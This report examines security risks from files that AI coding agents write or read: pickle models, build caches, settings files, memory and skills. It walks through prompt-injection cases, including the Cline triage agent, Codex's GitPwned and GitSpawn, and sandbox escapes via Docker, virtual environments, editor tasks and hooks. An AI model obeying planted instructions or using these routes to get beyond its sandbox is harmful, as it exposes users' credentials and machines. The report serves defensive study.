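A restricted loader can stop a malicious file whether or not anybody reads a warning. Kellas and colleagues tested restricted loaders on their 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted mode stopped all 84 malicious models, but it also refused 95 of the harmless ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which classes and functions a harmless model from that library could need, and permits only those. It also stopped all 84 malicious models, and it refused 51 of the harmless ones.

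JFrog, which sells a scanning service, argues against strict allowlists because they slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off. There is evidence for this. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted mode could not load. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the restriction off in their loading code so that their models would work. But an overly strict allowlist produces an error that somebody can investigate, whereas a denylist fails without anyone noticing, so the error seems clearly preferable for files from strangers.

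### Models that need their own code

Some models cannot run without code that their authors supply, for example because they have an unusual internal structure. A library runs this code only if the user permits it, and the code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). In the online discussions it examined, some developers believed that the permission only let the library read a model's descriptive data.

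Storing a model's weights in safetensors doesn't protect against this code, and model scanners help little. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading, because these tools examine saved objects, not ordinary programs. A search for known malware signatures found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of malware in the rest.

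Of the five model-sharing sites in the study, only Hugging Face documented automatic security scanning, which it runs on every upload. None isolated a model's code from the rest of the user's machine.

### What carries over to files written by agents

If an agent's results file and a stranger's model are both pickles, Python loads them the same way, and a harmful instruction does the same thing in either. But a model from Hugging Face comes from somebody the user has probably never met, it has usually been scanned, and the site may show a warning beside it. The research group's own agent wrote the results file, which appears in a folder where the group expects to find it and isn't scanned unless somebody has arranged for that. Python's advice to load only trusted data is of little use here, because the group does trust the file.

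Unlike Hugging Face, the group knows what the file should contain. Scanners on the site raise so many false alarms largely because a model may legitimately use classes from hundreds of libraries. The nightly job needs only a table of measurements, so it could refuse everything else without rejecting a legitimate file. Kellas and colleagues point out that PickleBall's approach would work outside machine learning as long as the type of object to be loaded is known in advance. This is true of most files that agents pass to scheduled jobs. If the group cannot give up pickle altogether, a strict allowlist is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent's output, even though it is a nuisance for shared models.

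The rates of malicious files apply much less well to agents. People uploaded the malicious models on purpose, so the share of the site's models that are malicious doesn't indicate how often an agent might write a dangerous file. No study described here measured that.

Agents may create more pickle files without anyone choosing the format. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their models as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found versions that other people had trained further and published with an extra pickle file of training settings. An agent asked to do the same kind of training with the same tools would probably create the same kind of file.

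A scan at upload also covers only the copy on the site. After a library downloads a model, it caches a copy on the user's machine and loads that copy from then on. Siddiq and colleagues list as a threat an attacker who replaces the cached copy, so that the altered version runs while the online original stays clean. An agent that can write to the cache folder could make the same change, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it.

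## Caches shared between trusted and untrusted work

A cache stores the results of earlier work for reuse, such as the copy of a downloaded model that a library keeps on the user's machine. A program looks up each entry by an agreed name, called a key, and does the work itself only if it finds no entry.

A program that uses a cached result often skips the checks that were part of producing it. Suppose the research group's agent cleans each day's measurements, rejecting impossible temperatures, and caches the cleaned table. A program that finds the table in the cache doesn't clean the measurements again, so it will accept an impossible temperature that somebody has since put in the table.

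A cache key usually describes the saved result, for example "cleaned measurements, 3 March", but not who stored it. When programs with different permissions share a cache, the most trusted program may therefore use an entry written by the least trusted one. Cache poisoning is placing false content in a cache so that a later user receives it as genuine. That user gets wrong numbers if the content is a table, and may run it if it is a program.

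### Four kinds of cache

| Cache | Who writes it | Who reads it | What the reader usually verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build cache | Automated jobs that compile or test a project | Later jobs on the same project, sometimes including the release job | That the key matches |
| Package cache | The package manager, or any program with access to its folder | Later installations | Often the original download, seldom the unpacked copy |
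| Compiled-bytecode cache | The programming language's own software, or any program with access to the folder | The same software, when the program next starts | That the entry is up to date |
| Library cache on disk | An application that uses the library | The same application, or others that share the folder | Often only that the key matches |

Build caches speed up the automated jobs that compile, test and release software. GitHub, which hosts software projects, runs these jobs on temporary machines that start out clean, so without a cache each job would have to download the project's components again. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, jobs share a cache based on the branch (line of development) they run on, whatever their identity, and they restore entries exactly as they find them. GitHub therefore advises treating restored files as untrusted input. Depot's *GitHub Actions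 cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) reports that the company's cache was shared more widely until September 2025. Any project in an organisation could read entries that any other had saved, so a private project could pick up an entry from a public one.

Package caches store packages, which are ready-made software components that programmers download from public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package manager can check each download against a fingerprint of the expected contents that the project keeps on record. But projects often cache packages after unpacking them, and the fingerprint doesn't cover the unpacked folder. Some package caches also hold container images, which are complete software environments. One such image in OpenAI's package cache was replaced with no outside attacker involved.

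Compiled-bytecode caches are easy to overlook because programmers rarely open them. Python translates source code into a form called bytecode and saves it so that the program starts faster next time. Before reusing the bytecode, Python by default checks whether the source file's size and modification date match those recorded with it. This check can detect outdated bytecode but not an unfaithful translation, so someone could read the source code, find nothing wrong, and still run something different. Deleting the saved bytecode is normally safe because Python can recompile it from the source.

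Library caches vary the most, because what they store depends on the application. DiskCache, a Python library that saves results in a folder, uses pickle by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69872*, anyone who can write to the folder can therefore run code in the application that reads it. The flaw affects all versions up to 5.6.3, and Debian's *CVE-2025-69872* marks the library as vulnerable in every Debian release it lists.

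The severity depends on who can write to the folder. Wiz's *CVE-2025-69872* reports severity scores of 9.8, 7.3 and 5.2 out of 10 from different bodies, which did not all use the same version of the scoring system. The lowest score, also given in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2447* (2026), is based on an attacker who already has limited access to the machine. As with LangGraph's checkpoints, an agent may have that access from the start if its workspace includes the cache folder. Keeping the folder private to the program that uses it would remove that risk.

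### The Cline incident

A shared build cache gave strangers a possible route to the publishing credentials of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a GitHub job to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on a project's page. The job ran Anthropic's model Claude on each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job, and Claude could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore open an issue containing a prompt injection to make Claude run commands of the attacker's choice.

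The maintainers had otherwise limited the job. It could read the project's code but not change it, had no publishing credentials, and ran on a temporary machine. But it shared a cache with the job that released a test version of Cline every night. An entry left in that cache would outlast the machine, and the nightly job might then run the entry's contents with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

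Two features of the cache gave less protection than they appeared to. The nightly job's key included a fingerprint of the project's list of packages, which showed that an entry was meant for the current list but not that it held the packages on it. GitHub also prevents a job from overwriting an existing entry, but the security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* that this had become a weak defence, because a recent change in how GitHub clears out old entries let an attacker replace them much faster.

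The credentials also gave more access than a test release required. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie credentials to a publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the test and full versions of Cline's command-line program shared one package. Anyone who took the nightly job's credentials could therefore have published a full release.

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks, but Cline did not fix it. Khan had tested the prompt injection only on a copy of the project, where Claude followed the planted instructions in every attempt. After Khan published the findings on 9 February, Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

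Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token (a stored secret that lets its holder publish) and left the exposed one active. They then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February somebody emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials.

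At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) says that a monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Cline later checked every release since 21 December and found no other unauthorised ones.

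The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident's severity as low and describes OpenClaw as legitimate software. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install because it can run a background process that survives restarts. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, reports that Cline version 2.3.0 neither installed nor started that process. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately.

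### The figure of 4,000 machines

StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, which the security vendor Grith described as machines in the title of its post about the incident, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. One person may download a package several times, and automated build systems often install it again for each job. But a company that keeps its own copy may install it on many machines after a single download.

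The figure of 4,000 is plausible as a count of downloads. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the package between 19 January and 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the unauthorised version seems to have been downloaded at roughly the package's usual rate. Microsoft's threat intelligence team, quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Nobody has published a count of affected machines.

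### What remains unconfirmed

Accounts of the incident differ on how much is known about the theft of the token. Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, says in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Grith states as fact that all three publishing credentials were stolen through the cache, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Cline presents the flaw as the cause but describes the theft through the cache only as something an attacker could have done.

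The cache is still the most likely route. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed several times in an unusual way. Khan, who had published a tool called Cacheract to demonstrate cache poisoning, recognised the failures as a sign of that tool. The anonymous email about working credentials came a week later.

The failures suggest that somebody tampered with the cache, but they don't show whether that person did it by manipulating the issue-sorting agent. Khan called the agent the most obvious starting point but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. It is also unclear whether the same person tampered with the cache, wrote the email and published version 2.3.0. Anyone could have used Khan's public tool. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent was exposed in this way, but weaker evidence that somebody attacked through it.

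### Separating caches by trust

GitHub has since closed the route that Khan described. Previously, any job could write to the shared cache, regardless of which event had started it. Since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can start can read the cache of a project's main branch but not write to it. This restriction covers jobs started by a new issue, because anyone can open one on a public project, so an agent like Cline's could no longer leave an entry for the nightly job. It could still use entries that trusted jobs had saved, so most projects lose little speed.

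Under the new rule, a job's write access to the shared cache depends on who can start the job, not on what it reads. Scheduled jobs keep write access, so an agent that reads the day's new issues every evening could still write to the cache, even though strangers wrote the text it reads. The people who set up such an agent have to limit it themselves.

The simplest safeguard is to give an agent that reads public text no way to write files or run commands. Sorting issues requires little more than reading them and posting replies. Cline wrote that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and has said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell.

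Cline also stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. This protects releases from poisoned cache entries, whether an agent, an outsider or a careless colleague wrote them. Releases take a few minutes longer, but the delay seems well justified for a job that runs once a night.

Cline's remaining fix was to publish to npm only with short-lived credentials. The release job proves its identity to npm each time and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no stored token to steal. Such a credential issued in early February would have been useless by 17 February. However, a project also has to turn off publishing with stored tokens. Likhith found that Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used short-lived credentials, and Plate inferred from the package's public records that Cline had left token publishing enabled as well.

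Short-lived credentials did not protect TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript packages, from an attack in May 2026. No AI agent appears in the published accounts, but the route through the cache was similar. An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a job that checked the proposal ran the outsider's code, which poisoned the cache. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for building software securely, the release job then restored the poisoned packages, and their code stole the job's credential while it was still valid.

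The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions stole credentials from developers' machines and build systems, and the software company Grafana Labs was among those hit. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack purged its caches and removed the job settings that had let outsiders' code run with the project's permissions.

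The malicious TanStack packages also carried valid provenance, a record of the project and job that built each package. The records were accurate because TanStack's own release job had built the packages. Cline's unauthorised version had no such record, which was one reason StepSecurity became suspicious. Checking provenance can therefore expose a package published with a stolen token, but not one built by a genuine release job that had restored a poisoned cache. SLSA's stricter standard, Build Level 3, addresses this by requiring that no build can place false entries in a cache that another build uses.

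A person can also check a release before it reaches users. In May 2026 GitHub, which runs npm, introduced an option that holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second form of identification, so stolen publishing credentials alone would not be enough to release a package. Projects have to turn the option on, and the maintainer still has to notice any problem with the version before approving it.

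## Project and tool settings that run commands

Many settings files exist to name commands, so a settings file can cause a command to run without a program mistaking it for something else. This differs from a poisoned cache entry, which does harm because a program mistakes it for a genuine result.

Developers write the commands that build, test and start a project into its settings, and everyone's tools then run them. This saves new team members from having to find out which version of Python the project needs, how to run its tests and which programs to start first. Developers usually keep these settings in the project folder so that colleagues receive them with the code, but that also puts them in the workspace, where an agent can normally write.

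### Five kinds of settings

| Kind | Reading program | Trigger | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks | The code editor | Someone opens the project | The user's |
| Git settings | Git | A check for changed files, often in the background | Those of whoever started Git, usually the user |
| Python virtual environments | The editor's Python extension | Someone opens the project, or a new environment appears | The user's |
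| Agent hooks | The agent's own software, outside its sandbox | An event in a session, such as the end of a turn | The user's |
| Shell startup files | The shell | Someone opens a terminal window | The user's |

Editor tasks are commands that a code editor runs for a project, such as one that compiles it. VS Code, a popular editor from Microsoft, can start a task when someone opens the project. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, notes that this feature is documented and that Google's editor Antigravity, which is built on VS Code, inherits it.

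Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, can run helper programs named in a project's settings. One such helper tracks which files have changed, which speeds up status checks, according to Git's manual, because Git can avoid scanning the disk. Editors and agents run status checks in the background, so the helper may start without anyone typing a Git command.

A Python virtual environment is a folder containing a project's own Python program and packages, which keeps projects from interfering with each other. Editors use it to determine how to run the project, although it is not a settings file in the usual sense. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, comes with a Python extension that runs the Python program in each environment it finds to check the Python version.

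A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically when a specified event occurs. A team might use one to format the code whenever an agent finishes editing.

Shell startup files belong to a user rather than a project. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, runs its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal window. The file is in the user's home folder, outside the workspace, so a sandbox should stop an agent from changing it directly.

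A developer's account usually has access to a lot. Cohen and colleagues note that source code, cloud credentials, browser sessions and the right to publish packages are often all available on the same machine.

### Pillar's seven findings

In July 2026 Cohen and colleagues published seven findings about Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They sorted the causes into four types. A sandbox may rely on a denylist. A tool may treat project settings as data even though another program will run them. It may approve a command by name without checking what the command will do this time. Or it may leave the agent able to reach a powerful background program outside the sandbox.

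| What the agent could use | Tool | Type of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hook | Cursor | Settings treated as data | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| A Python virtual environment | Cursor | Settings treated as data | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git settings in an unusual place | Cursor | Settings treated as data | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| An editor task | Antigravity | Settings treated as data | Google accepted the finding but lowered its severity; no patch as of July 2026 |
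| A Git command that can write files | Codex CLI | Command trusted by name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Docker Desktop | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Background program within reach | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0; OpenAI classed it as informational; the Gemini CLI team called it documented behaviour |
| Features of macOS that the sandbox left open | Antigravity | Denylist | Google accepted the finding but lowered its severity; no patch as of July 2026 |

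In the first four, the agent wrote a file that its sandbox allowed, and a program outside the sandbox later ran it.

The delay was shortest with Cursor's hooks. Cursor accepted hooks in the format of Claude Code, a rival agent. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that Cursor's agent could write such a hook into the workspace, and that Cursor would run it without approval when the agent's turn ended. Cohen thinks this happened because designers tend to protect their own product's settings but regard support for another product's format as harmless. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the hook could come from a malicious project or from a file the agent had created. Cohen recommends that tools run hooks under the same limits as the agent's other commands, or at least ask the user first and show which file the hook came from.

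The virtual-environment flaw arose because Cursor's sandbox protected the user's home folder but treated everything in the workspace as inert. An agent could replace an environment's Python program, and the Python extension would run the replacement when checking its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, confirmed this by having the replacement record which program had started it. Blocking writes to folders with the usual names would not have helped, because the extension recognises an environment by its contents, not its name. Lisichkin suggests turning off the automatic search for environments or preventing the agent from changing the files that make them up. Pillar's summary says only that Cursor fixed the flaw, while NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* gives the fixed version as 3.1.2. Anyone who stopped updating at 3.0.0, which fixed the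 hooks flaw, would still be exposed.

According to Intruder, a manipulated agent in Cursor versions before 2.5 could write to poorly protected Git settings, and Git would later run the commands outside the sandbox. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) describes a later case in which the sandbox blocked the usual settings file. But Git lets a project keep its settings elsewhere, and the agent could create a new repository that did so. Cursor's Git extension detected the repository and ran a routine status check, which started the helper named in its settings. Cohen argues that the sandbox wrongly protected a filename when the danger came from what Git does with the file. A sandbox has to follow Git's rules about where settings can be, and an editor shouldn't run helpers from a repository that appeared during an agent's session until the user has confirmed it.

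Antigravity's file-writing tools blocked writes outside the workspace. Inside it, they blocked writes to Git's settings and several of the editor's settings, but not to the file that defines editor tasks. An agent could therefore add a task that the editor would run with the user's permissions when the user next reopened the project, possibly long after the agent's session had ended.

Roo Code, a coding agent that works with VS Code, had nearly the same gap ten months earlier. *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (mrubens, 2025) reports that the agent protected the folder where VS Code usually keeps a project's settings but not `.code-workspace` files, which can also contain tasks. A manipulated agent could write one of these files, and the editor might run its tasks when the user reopened the project. This was possible only if the user had let the agent write files without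 asking, which is off by default. In version 3.26.0, Roo Code's developers added these files to the protected list, so the agent now has to ask before writing one. The list is another denylist, and Lisichkin would prefer that editors never automatically run settings written by an agent.

### When checking the agent's work is the trigger

In the Codex finding, Git also ran a program named in its settings, but the agent changed those settings with a command. Codex had a list of supposedly harmless commands that it ran without approval or a sandbox. One was a Git command that displays past changes and can also write its output to a file. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that prompt injection could lead Codex to change the project's Git settings with this command. The next time the user asked Git to show what had changed, Git ran a program of the attacker's choice.

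That makes review after the fact less reassuring, and Claude Code's auto mode partly relies on it. For a user of the vulnerable Codex, inspecting the agent's edits this way would have triggered the attack.

Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and OpenAI released the fix on 4 February. The bug-bounty staff who first handled the report could not reproduce the attack because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. Fogel replied that refusal is probabilistic, so a model may refuse nine times and comply the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would have stopped the attack.

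OpenAI later disclosed another route that combined received and agent-written files. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, an attacker could prepare a project whose instructions led Codex to change its own settings by running a file-writing Git command without approval. When Codex next loaded those settings, it could start a program the attacker controlled. Codex's default sandbox on macOS and Linux could still block the write if the settings were outside the permitted folders.

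### From one command to every new terminal

Docker Desktop runs software in containers on a developer's machine. Its background service has wide access to that machine, including the user's home folder, and the agent's sandbox does not limit the service. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) found that agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could use the service to make changes they could not make themselves, if the user had given them network access. In the demonstration, the service added a harmless command to the user's shell startup file, so the command ran whenever the user opened a terminal.

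The virtual environment and editor task demonstrations described above also changed the startup file. In each case the agent could write only inside the workspace, but the program that ran its file had the user's rights and could write in the home folder. A single command was therefore enough for persistence, because the new line would remain in the startup file even if the user deleted the project or uninstalled the agent.

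Pillar's summary table labels the Docker finding "fixed", but this is true only of Cursor. Lutra Security's *Sandbox escape via launching privileged containers* (2026) reports that Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0. OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but declined to issue a CVE because Codex denies access to services like Docker's unless the user's settings explicitly allow it. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had patched their tools, but the four tools come from only three companies, and one of them, Google, had patched neither of the Antigravity findings.

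### Settings that arrive with a project

Dangerous settings already in a project can run commands without an agent writing anything. Editors and agents try to prevent this with a trust prompt, where the user decides whether to trust the project before the tool runs anything from it.

A trust prompt protects users only if the tool waits for their answer before running a project's code. CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Claude Code disclosed in October 2025, let code from someone else's project run before the user accepted the prompt. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111.

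In September 2026 the company Manifold Security disclosed eight similar flaws in seven command-line agents, under the name GitSpawn, all involving files the agent received. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that a project's own Git settings named a command, and the agent caused Git to run it outside the sandbox without approval. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* explains that most agents run Git commands at launch to find out which project they are in and what has changed since last time. Git read the settings as it always does, and Manifold located the fault in "the ordinary plumbing underneath" the model.

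In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build at the first keystroke. In goose, an open-source agent, the command ran before the agent had contacted a model (according to its developers' advisory), so better training against prompt injection could not have prevented it.

GitSpawn doesn't work through an ordinary clone, the usual way to copy a project from a site like GitHub, because cloning leaves out the original's Git settings. The settings survive if the project arrives as an archive, on a USB stick, or through a shared drive or synchronised folder. Cloning therefore protects most people who download open-source software, but a contractor whose client sends a project as a compressed folder is still exposed.

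By 1 September, fixes were available for goose, Cursor and the first of two flaws in Claude Code. When Manifold retested the other agents that day, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second feature of Claude Code still ran commands from a project's settings.

OpenAI published three records about Codex at the same time and credited three unrelated research groups. Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* describes a case in which the helper program could read, change or delete the user's files. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers a related flaw in the desktop version. That flaw involved different Git settings, and exploiting it required only that the user open the project. The record lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 but a chance of exploitation below 1%, and the flaw was not on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. Still, if several groups found the same weakness independently, it probably isn't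 hard to find.

The weakness is also old. The Hacker News cites a Sonar analysis that traced the same trust prompt bypass in VS Code and the JetBrains editors to flaws with identifiers from 2021 and 2022. Those editors have since been fixed. Anthropic fixed the weakness in Claude Code in November 2025 by no longer running the status check before the user answered the prompt. Manifold found the early check again in a version released in June 2026, and Anthropic fixed the problem again within three releases. A fix that depends on the order of startup steps is evidently easy to undo by accident, so it seems safer to have Git ignore the project's helper programs whenever an agent is only gathering information.

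### What the Miasma worm used

Researchers found most of these flaws before any known attack used them, but attackers have used settings files in the Miasma worm. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, the worm affected 121 repositories and started one malicious program through seven kinds of settings file, which belonged to Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. The program searched for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and copied them to public repositories that the attacker had created.

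In one project, a single change added a malicious program and five settings files that each started it. The change looked like routine maintenance by an automated account. The only harmful content in the settings files was the instruction to start the program, so a scanner looking for malicious code in them would have found very little.

Developers received these files with the repository, and the attacker didn't have to manipulate a coding agent. Some of the settings files ran the program as soon as a developer opened the folder or started an agent session, and others ran it when the developer installed components or ran tests. If the attacker had hidden the program in the source code instead, it would have run only when somebody ran the project. The files covered seven tools, so the attacker didn't need to know which ones a victim used. Unlike Git's own settings, these files are part of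 the project's contents, so an ordinary clone includes them.

The 121 are repositories, not machines on which the program ran. Tools that run commands when a developer opens a folder or starts a session usually show a trust prompt first, but SafeDep says developers click through it without reading. This is plausible given how readily Claude Code users accept permission prompts, although a trust prompt appears only once per project, so people have less reason to stop paying attention to it.

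### Settings for the whole machine

Some settings apply to everyone who uses a computer. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *One Writable Folder, Every User Compromised*, examined how Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI load these settings on Windows. All four read them from folders where any ordinary user could create files. One user could therefore add a settings file that named a command, and when another user started the tool, it would run the command with that user's rights, including administrator rights if they had them. In Codex, the same file could also switch off the sandbox and the approval prompts.

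Here, a person, or malicious software running under that person's account, wrote the file. It did not come from an agent or a received project, and no prompt injection took place. But an agent without a sandbox can write wherever its user can, including this folder.

The standard way for Windows programs to avoid this is to create the folder during installation and let only administrators write to it. Anthropic received the report in January 2026 and moved Claude Code's machine-wide settings to a protected folder. Anthropic emailed affected customers beforehand because the move could disrupt companies that relied on the old location. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-35603. The other three tools were still exposed when Kalendarov and colleagues published their account in June. Google said it would update its documentation, OpenAI's bounty programme had confirmed the problem without committing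 to a fix, and Cursor had given no formal reply after five months. Administrators can meanwhile create the folders themselves and restrict access to them.

### Who is responsible for a poisoned project?

Google classified Pillar's two findings about Antigravity as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because they were difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing a prompt injection. According to The Next Web's summary, Pillar responded that trusting such a project is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce.

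Google's argument is strong when the whole project is malicious. A developer who trusts a project will probably build it or run its tests, and either could run the attacker's code without an agent. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) accept this point in *Takedown*, a study of eight coding agents. They call an attacker who controls the workspace "a relatively strong adversary" and treat the case as a worst-case test. A dangerous editor task adds fairly little to what such an attacker could already do.

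But the project doesn't have to be malicious. Lee and colleagues assume only that a good project contains one bad file, for instance in a component that somebody else maintains. The harmful text may also be outside the project, in which case the user could be right to trust the project itself. In Fogel's demonstration, a user asked Codex for help with a list of changes and pointed it to outside documentation, which contained the planted instruction.

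A trust prompt protects even less against a task that an agent adds to a file after the user has approved the project. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI Command Injection Vulnerability* describes a related problem with received files. Codex trusted a settings file based on its location, so after the user approved the file, somebody could replace its harmless contents with malicious commands and Codex would not prompt the user again.

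Another problem with Google's position is that it discounts a way around Antigravity's Secure Mode and sandbox because the agent must follow a bad instruction, when those protections are meant to limit the damage if an agent does so. That requirement does make an attack less likely. But Roo Code's developers, whose flaw had the same requirement, described it as highly complex to exploit and still rated its severity high because of what an attacker could do. OpenAI scored the Codex flaw at 8.6 out of 10, although it also depended on prompt injection.

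Pillar's claim about everyday use is also too broad. Developers ask agents to read unfamiliar documentation and code every day, but that doesn't mean agents often follow instructions hidden there. The bounty staff's failure to reproduce the Codex attack shows that a model may refuse. Lee and colleagues got five of the eight agents to run commands of their choice without approval, which shows that such attacks were practical in 2025, but their tests did not measure how often they happen. Pillar also sells software for monitoring agents on developers' machines, and its demonstrations include no known victim.

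Google can reasonably argue that few Antigravity users will encounter this attack, but its case for leaving the problem to them is much weaker. Users can decide whether to trust the files already in a project, but they can't assess a file that doesn't exist yet. Only the editor's developers can make it prompt the user again when an agent has added a command since the user's last decision.

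## Notes, memory and skills that steer later sessions

A settings file that runs a command has to name the command somewhere, but the prose that agents read when they start work can have a similar effect without naming one. For example, a later agent that reads that the user prefers an older charting package takes this as guidance and may run commands to follow it.

Most of this prose is in instruction files, memory files and skills. Instruction files include CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex, and the user usually writes the first version. Memory files hold what the agent has recorded about the user, the project and past decisions. Without them, the research group would have to explain every morning which sensors it uses and how it likes its charts. Skills are often written by people the user doesn't know.

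### From one session to the next

The user can dictate a memory entry, the agent can save a fact it expects to be useful later, or a skill can write an entry. Agents also save text when they compact a long session, replacing the full record with a summary. The summary may draw on web pages, emails and error messages as well as the user's requests. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, warn that compaction can preserve a tool's error or text planted by an outsider, which influences what the agent does later.

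The agent typically stores these entries as plain text, with long-term lessons in one file and daily notes in others. In the next session, its software automatically gives the model some files, and the model opens others only if they seem relevant. Either way, the model can't reliably identify who or what wrote an entry.

Where an agent saves an entry determines which projects it can affect. Agents load user-level files, which are in the user's home folder, in every project, but they load project-level files only in the project those files belong to. Suppose the research group's agent is working on data from American weather stations and notes that temperatures are in Fahrenheit. The note is correct in that project's file, but in a user-level file it might lead the agent to convert European readings that are already in Celsius.

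*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 12 agents and confirmed 282 sources from which the agents load text into the model's input. Of these, 181 applied to one project, 74 to all of a user's projects and 27 to a single session. Vendors often don't document these sources, so users who want to check them all might not know where to look.

Saving text can also give it more authority. Developers train models to prioritize the system's instructions over the user's, and both over the output of tools, so a web page that an agent fetches with a tool has low priority. If the agent copies a sentence from that page into a project's instruction file, Codex and Claude Code load the sentence in the next session with the user's priority, and six of the other agents, including Cline and OpenClaw, load it with the system's priority.

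### Skills from strangers

An agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at the start of a session, but reads a skill's full instructions only when the skill seems relevant. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that text in the description can therefore influence an agent that never uses the skill. A skill may also include a script, and the model normally sees the script's output but not its code.

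A user approves a skill once, when installing it, and the approval covers every later session. It applies to the skill's identity rather than its exact text, so the author can rewrite the skill without new approval.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main skill registry for OpenClaw, in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign of malicious skills on 1 February. By 5 February the security company Antiy had counted at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

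These skills installed programs that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The count covers skills, not victims, and much of the harm came from ordinary malware rather than from text that steered later sessions. But some ClawHub skills both installed malware and steered later sessions. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Snyk documented skills that altered the files OpenClaw reads for its identity and memory.

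Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove copies elsewhere. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports, citing Zenity Labs, that a malicious skill on another site, skills.sh, accumulated more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms took it down within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained on mirror sites and users' machines. The campaign also inflated its popularity figures, so it may have reached far fewer people than the installation count.

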